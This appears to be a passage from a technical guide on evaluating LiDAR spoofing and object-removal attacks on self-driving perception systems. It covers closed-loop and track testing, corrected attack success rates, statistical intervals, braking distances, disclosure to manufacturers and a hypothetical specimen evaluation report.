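Detector results can also understate the danger. In real recordings of the mirror attack, Bouferroum and colleagues found that CenterPoint labelled the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans, and PointPillars in four. On the three recordings with the largest mirror, Autoware's simpler method of grouping points put an obstacle in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans. An evaluator who looked only at the labels would have seen a minor problem, although the two counts aren't directly comparable because they cover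 different sets of recordings.

The next step is therefore a closed-loop test of the complete driving system. It should include scenes in which the detector failed and a random sample of scenes in which it didn't. Each scene needs several runs, because small differences in software timing can change the outcome. Once the vehicle brakes, its scans no longer match those from the same drive without the anomaly, so evaluators have to compare how the drives end rather than individual scans.

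Finally, evaluators should repeat a random sample of the simulated attacks, including both successes and failures, with real equipment on a closed track. Repeating only the successes would miss attacks that the simulation wrongly predicted would fail. Zhang, Panse and colleagues have not yet checked their benchmark against real laser equipment, and they describe doing so as important future work.

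A physical check can be modest. Bouferroum and colleagues placed a real mirror in an indoor scene and compared the measured phantom with a simulated one. The measured points typically lay six centimetres from the nearest simulated point. This supports the simulation's geometry but doesn't test the phantom's brightness, which they set using measurements from the real recordings.

Track tests have to protect the people involved. Sato and colleagues had a private road to themselves and gave protective goggles to anyone the laser might reach. Yahia and colleagues kept their speeds low for safety. At higher speeds, a human could drive while the software runs without control of the brakes and records the commands it would have given.

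Evaluators should obtain the sensor maker's consent for these tests. The company can warn them about possible damage, confirm how the sensor handles its pulses and start work on a fix. But the company might also try to delay or block an embarrassing result. A written agreement made before the test can let the company correct factual errors and request a short delay without letting it stop publication.

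### Counting only the losses that the attack caused

As with the removal results in *ATLAS*, the raw success rate can include cars that the detector would have missed anyway. Suppose that a test has 100 target cars. The detector misses 20 of them on clean data and 50 under attack, including the same 20:

| | Found under attack | Missed under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on the clean twin | 50 | 30 | 80 |
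| Missed on the clean twin | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raw success rate is 50%, but the attack hid only 30 of the 80 cars it could have hidden:

corrected success rate = targets found on the clean twin but missed under attack / targets found on the clean twin = 30 / 80 = 37.5%

This correction requires more than the totals. If, under attack, the detector had found all 20 cars it previously missed, the 50 it missed would all be new losses, and the corrected rate would be 50/80, or 62.5%. Such recoveries are possible. In the road test by Sato and colleagues, one detector found a pedestrian more often under attack than without it over the last ten metres. Evaluators therefore have to compare the results for each target with and without the attack, not just the two overall miss rates.

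A similar correction applies to phantoms. A detector might report 54 of 100 phantoms but have already reported a false car at four of those 54 places on the clean twins. The attack then caused 50 new false detections at the remaining 96 places, or 52%.

The correction can make comparisons between detectors unfair. A weak detector may find only the large, nearby cars on clean data. These are also the hardest to hide, so its corrected rate can look good. Evaluators should report the clean miss rate next to the corrected rate and compare detectors on the targets that all of them found on clean data.

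### How certain is a success rate?

If an attack succeeds in 54 of 100 independent attempts, the true rate could reasonably be higher or lower than 54%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this, gives the range for a measured share *p* from *n* attempts:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 44% to 63%. A margin of five percentage points either way requires almost 400 attacks.

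If each of the 100 attacks lasts 32 scans, treating all 3,200 scans as independent would wrongly shrink the interval to between 52% and 56%. A rough correction for the similarity between scans of the same attack divides the number of scans by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of scans per attack and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 32 and *ρ* = 0.8, the divisor is 25.8, so the 3,200 scans are worth about 124 independent ones.

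Evaluators can also use a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole stretches of a recording at random and recalculates the result each time. Bouferroum and colleagues did this for their defence, MirrorGuard, which removed 93.5% of 1,915 phantom points on one recording, with a 95% interval from 90.6% to 96.4%. Treating each point as independent would have given an interval from about 92.4% to 94.6%, less than half as wide. Even the wider interval covers only variation within that recording, so evaluators need recordings from more places to estimate performance elsewhere.

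Comparing two detectors takes fewer attacks if both face the same ones. Suppose that detector A fails in 54 of 100 attacks and detector B in 44. A alone fails in 15 attacks, B alone fails in five, and they have the same result in the other 80. If neither detector were better, a split at least as uneven as 15 to five would happen only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that B is better, even though the confidence intervals for their failure rates overlap.

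Results also vary between training runs. When Bouferroum and colleagues trained a neural network called SalsaNext three times with different random starting values, the three copies removed 89% of phantom points on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. An evaluation of a training method should therefore include several trained copies, while an evaluation of a finished product only needs the copy that will be on the road.

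### How long an error lasts and where it ends

Evaluators should report the longest unbroken run of errors as well as the success rate per scan, because the rate doesn't show whether the missed scans are consecutive. In a 32-scan attack with a 50% success rate, the detector might miss a car in every other scan, in which case tracking can probably bridge the gaps. But it might also miss the car in 16 scans in a row, leaving it undetected for 1.6 seconds.

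Multiplying the duration by the vehicle's speed converts it to distance. A speed of 60 km/h is 16.7 metres a second, so an attack that lasts 3.2 seconds, as each one in *ATLAS* does, covers

16.7 × 3.2 ≈ 53 metres

At 30 km/h, the same attack covers only 27 metres.

The vehicle's distance from the obstacle when the error ends often matters more than how long the error lasts. If the attack hides a parked car from 110 metres away, the detector finds the car again with 57 metres left, which is ample at 60 km/h. If the attack starts at 70 metres, only about 17 metres remain, less than the braking distance of 20 metres that Sato and colleagues assumed. Even if the vehicle brakes immediately, it hits the car at about 24 km/h. A processing delay of 0.2 seconds takes up another three metres and raises the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

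### Confidence, false alarms and braking

Evaluators should compare a phantom's confidence score with the scores the same detector gives real objects. In the mirror recordings, CenterPoint's highest score for the phantom was 0.705, and its median score for real objects was 0.70. A threshold high enough to reject every phantom would therefore have rejected about half of the real objects. For removal attacks, evaluators should measure how far the score of each target that is still detected falls below its score in the matching scene without the attack.

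False alarms on clean data show how much a detector or defence would interfere with normal driving. Evaluators should report them per hour or per kilometre and count any real objects that a defence hides. After Bouferroum and colleagues applied MirrorGuard to the mirror recordings, CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before. Only 21 were lost, but an evaluator would want to know what they were, because missing a pedestrian in the road is more dangerous than missing a distant parked car.

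At the vehicle level, the main outcomes to measure are collisions and needless hard braking. The definition of hard braking should exclude normal driving but include short stops, which were enough to cause rear-end collisions in the simulated mirror attacks. Recording the lowest speed, the strongest deceleration and the gap to the car behind helps catch such cases.

### Choices that evaluators dispute

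A simulation can cover thousands of scenes at dangerous speeds, and its makers know the origin of every return, but it contains only the effects they thought to include. Hardware tests capture effects that nobody modelled, but usually at low speed, in few places and in good weather. Simulation is better for comparing detectors, provided that hardware measurements set its limits and track tests check a sample of its predictions. For a claim about a particular vehicle, evaluators should give more weight to the hardware results.

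Evaluators should report both an attack's average success rate over many positions and its worst case, meaning its success rate at the positions where it works best. The average shows how the attack performs if the attacker chooses a position almost at random, but a careful attacker will look for a good one. A position can look like the worst case by luck. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success at each of 100 positions, and evaluators try it ten times at each. There is a 96% chance that it will succeed at least five times at one or more positions. New trials at the apparent worst position can show whether the attack really works better there.

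A fixed set of attacks lets researchers compare a detector from 2026 with one from 2028, but it becomes too easy as developers learn to pass it and attackers improve. Zhang, Panse and colleagues release the code that generates their attacks so that others can update them. A test could keep one part unchanged for comparison and add a new part each year, including attacks designed against current defences. Its operators should number every version and run some older detectors on each new one, so that nobody mistakes a harder test for a worse detector.

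Public test data let anyone check a result, but they also let developers train for the test. Good results under familiar conditions can be misleading. Bouferroum and colleagues found that LMNet, another neural network, removed 98% of phantom points when its training included other recordings at the same mirror angle, but only 50% when the test angle lay outside its training range. Operators could publish their method and some examples but withhold whole sites, sensors and mirror angles for the final test. Restricted data are harder for outsiders to check, so at least one independent group should have access to them. It also makes sense to restrict recordings that would help an attacker improve an attack.

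The hardest dispute is over who sets the pass mark. A developer knows the vehicle best but benefits from a lenient mark. Researchers who run a detector benchmark are more independent, but their success rates don't directly predict crashes. A regulator or independent assessor is better placed to set a limit on collisions and hard braking under a stated attack. Even they don't know reliably how often attacks happen, so the limit will partly be a judgement about how much harm is acceptable once one does.

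Whoever sets the pass mark should do so before seeing the results and should apply it to the upper end of the interval. Suppose the pass mark allows collisions in at most 5% of attempts. Two collisions in 60 attempts is a rate of 3.3%, but the 95% interval extends to 11%, so the vehicle fails. By the 3/*N* rule, a vehicle would need 60 attempts without a collision to show that its rate is probably below 5%.

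### Telling manufacturers before the public

Evaluators who find a new weakness should practise coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix it and agreeing with them on a publication date. For LiDAR, they usually include the sensor maker, the vehicle developer and the people who maintain the driving software. The sensor maker is best placed to contact any other companies whose vehicles use the same sensor. If a weakness puts people at immediate risk, evaluators should also tell the road-safety regulator.

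The private report should give the hardware and software versions, the test conditions, the clean and attacked recordings, and any measure that reduced the effect. The public version can describe the principle, the measured effect and its limits while omitting the equipment settings and aiming method.

Choosing when to publish a sensor weakness is harder than for an ordinary software flaw. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days, which is usually enough to write and distribute an update. A weakness in a sensor's receiver may require new hardware, and waiting until every vehicle has it could keep the public uninformed for years. A reasonable compromise is to publish after the developer has had time to add a temporary measure, such as slowing the vehicle when the LiDAR and cameras disagree.

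A study that introduces no new attack may not need this process. Bouferroum and colleagues reproduced the mirror attack that Yahia and colleagues had already disclosed, so they saw no need to notify a manufacturer. That reasoning would not apply to a test showing that a known attack works on a particular commercial vehicle, because the vehicle's weakness would be new information to its developer and to potential attackers.

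### A specimen report

The vehicle, settings and results in this example are hypothetical. A target counts as missed if the detector does not report it for at least 12 scans in a row, which is about how long a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h takes to cover its braking distance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a roadside attacker hide a parked car from Vehicle A at 60 km/h? |
| Vehicle | One roof LiDAR with timing randomization and no pulse fingerprinting; two front cameras; software version 4.2 |
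| Attacker | Behind the parked car; no access to the detector or its output; knows the sensor's wavelength but not its scan timing |
| Attack budget | Removal of 95% of returns across 20 degrees, as measured on the same sensor model; starts 70 m from the car and lasts 3.2 s (53 m) |
| Test data | 100 sequences from 100 sites, each with a clean twin and a copy processed with the attack turned off |
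| Pass mark | Collisions in fewer than 5% of attacks, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval; set by an independent assessor before the test |
| Targets missed | 20 of 100 on clean data; the same 20 with the attack turned off; 50 of 100 under attack |
| Corrected success rate | 30 of 80, or 37.5% (95% interval 28% to 48%) |
| Confidence of targets still found | Median 0.72 on clean data, 0.55 under attack |
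| Longest unbroken error | Median 1.9 s (32 m) among the 30 newly missed cars |
| Distance when the error ended | Less than 20 m for 12 of the 30 |
| False cars in the vehicle's path | 3 in the clean sequences, 4 in the attacked ones |
| Collisions in closed-loop simulation | 0 of 100 clean drives; 9 of 100 attacked drives (95% interval 5% to 16%) |
| Needless hard braking in simulation | 1 of 100 clean drives; 6 of 100 attacked drives |
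| Unintended anomalies | 60 drives with reflections, dark cars or other LiDARs: 2 with needless hard braking, 3 with a missed obstacle, no collisions |
| Track check | 20 attacks at up to 15 km/h with an inflatable car: hidden in 8 according to the simulation and in 6 on the track; same outcome in 16 |
| Limits | Dry weather, parked cars and one sensor model; no track test of automated driving at 60 km/h; no estimate of how often attacks happen |
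| Disclosure | Sensor maker consented to the track test; sensor maker and vehicle developer received the results 90 days before publication; attack recordings restricted |
| Decision | Fail: the interval for collisions extends to 16%, above the 5% limit. Retest after the developer changes how the software combines LiDAR and camera data |
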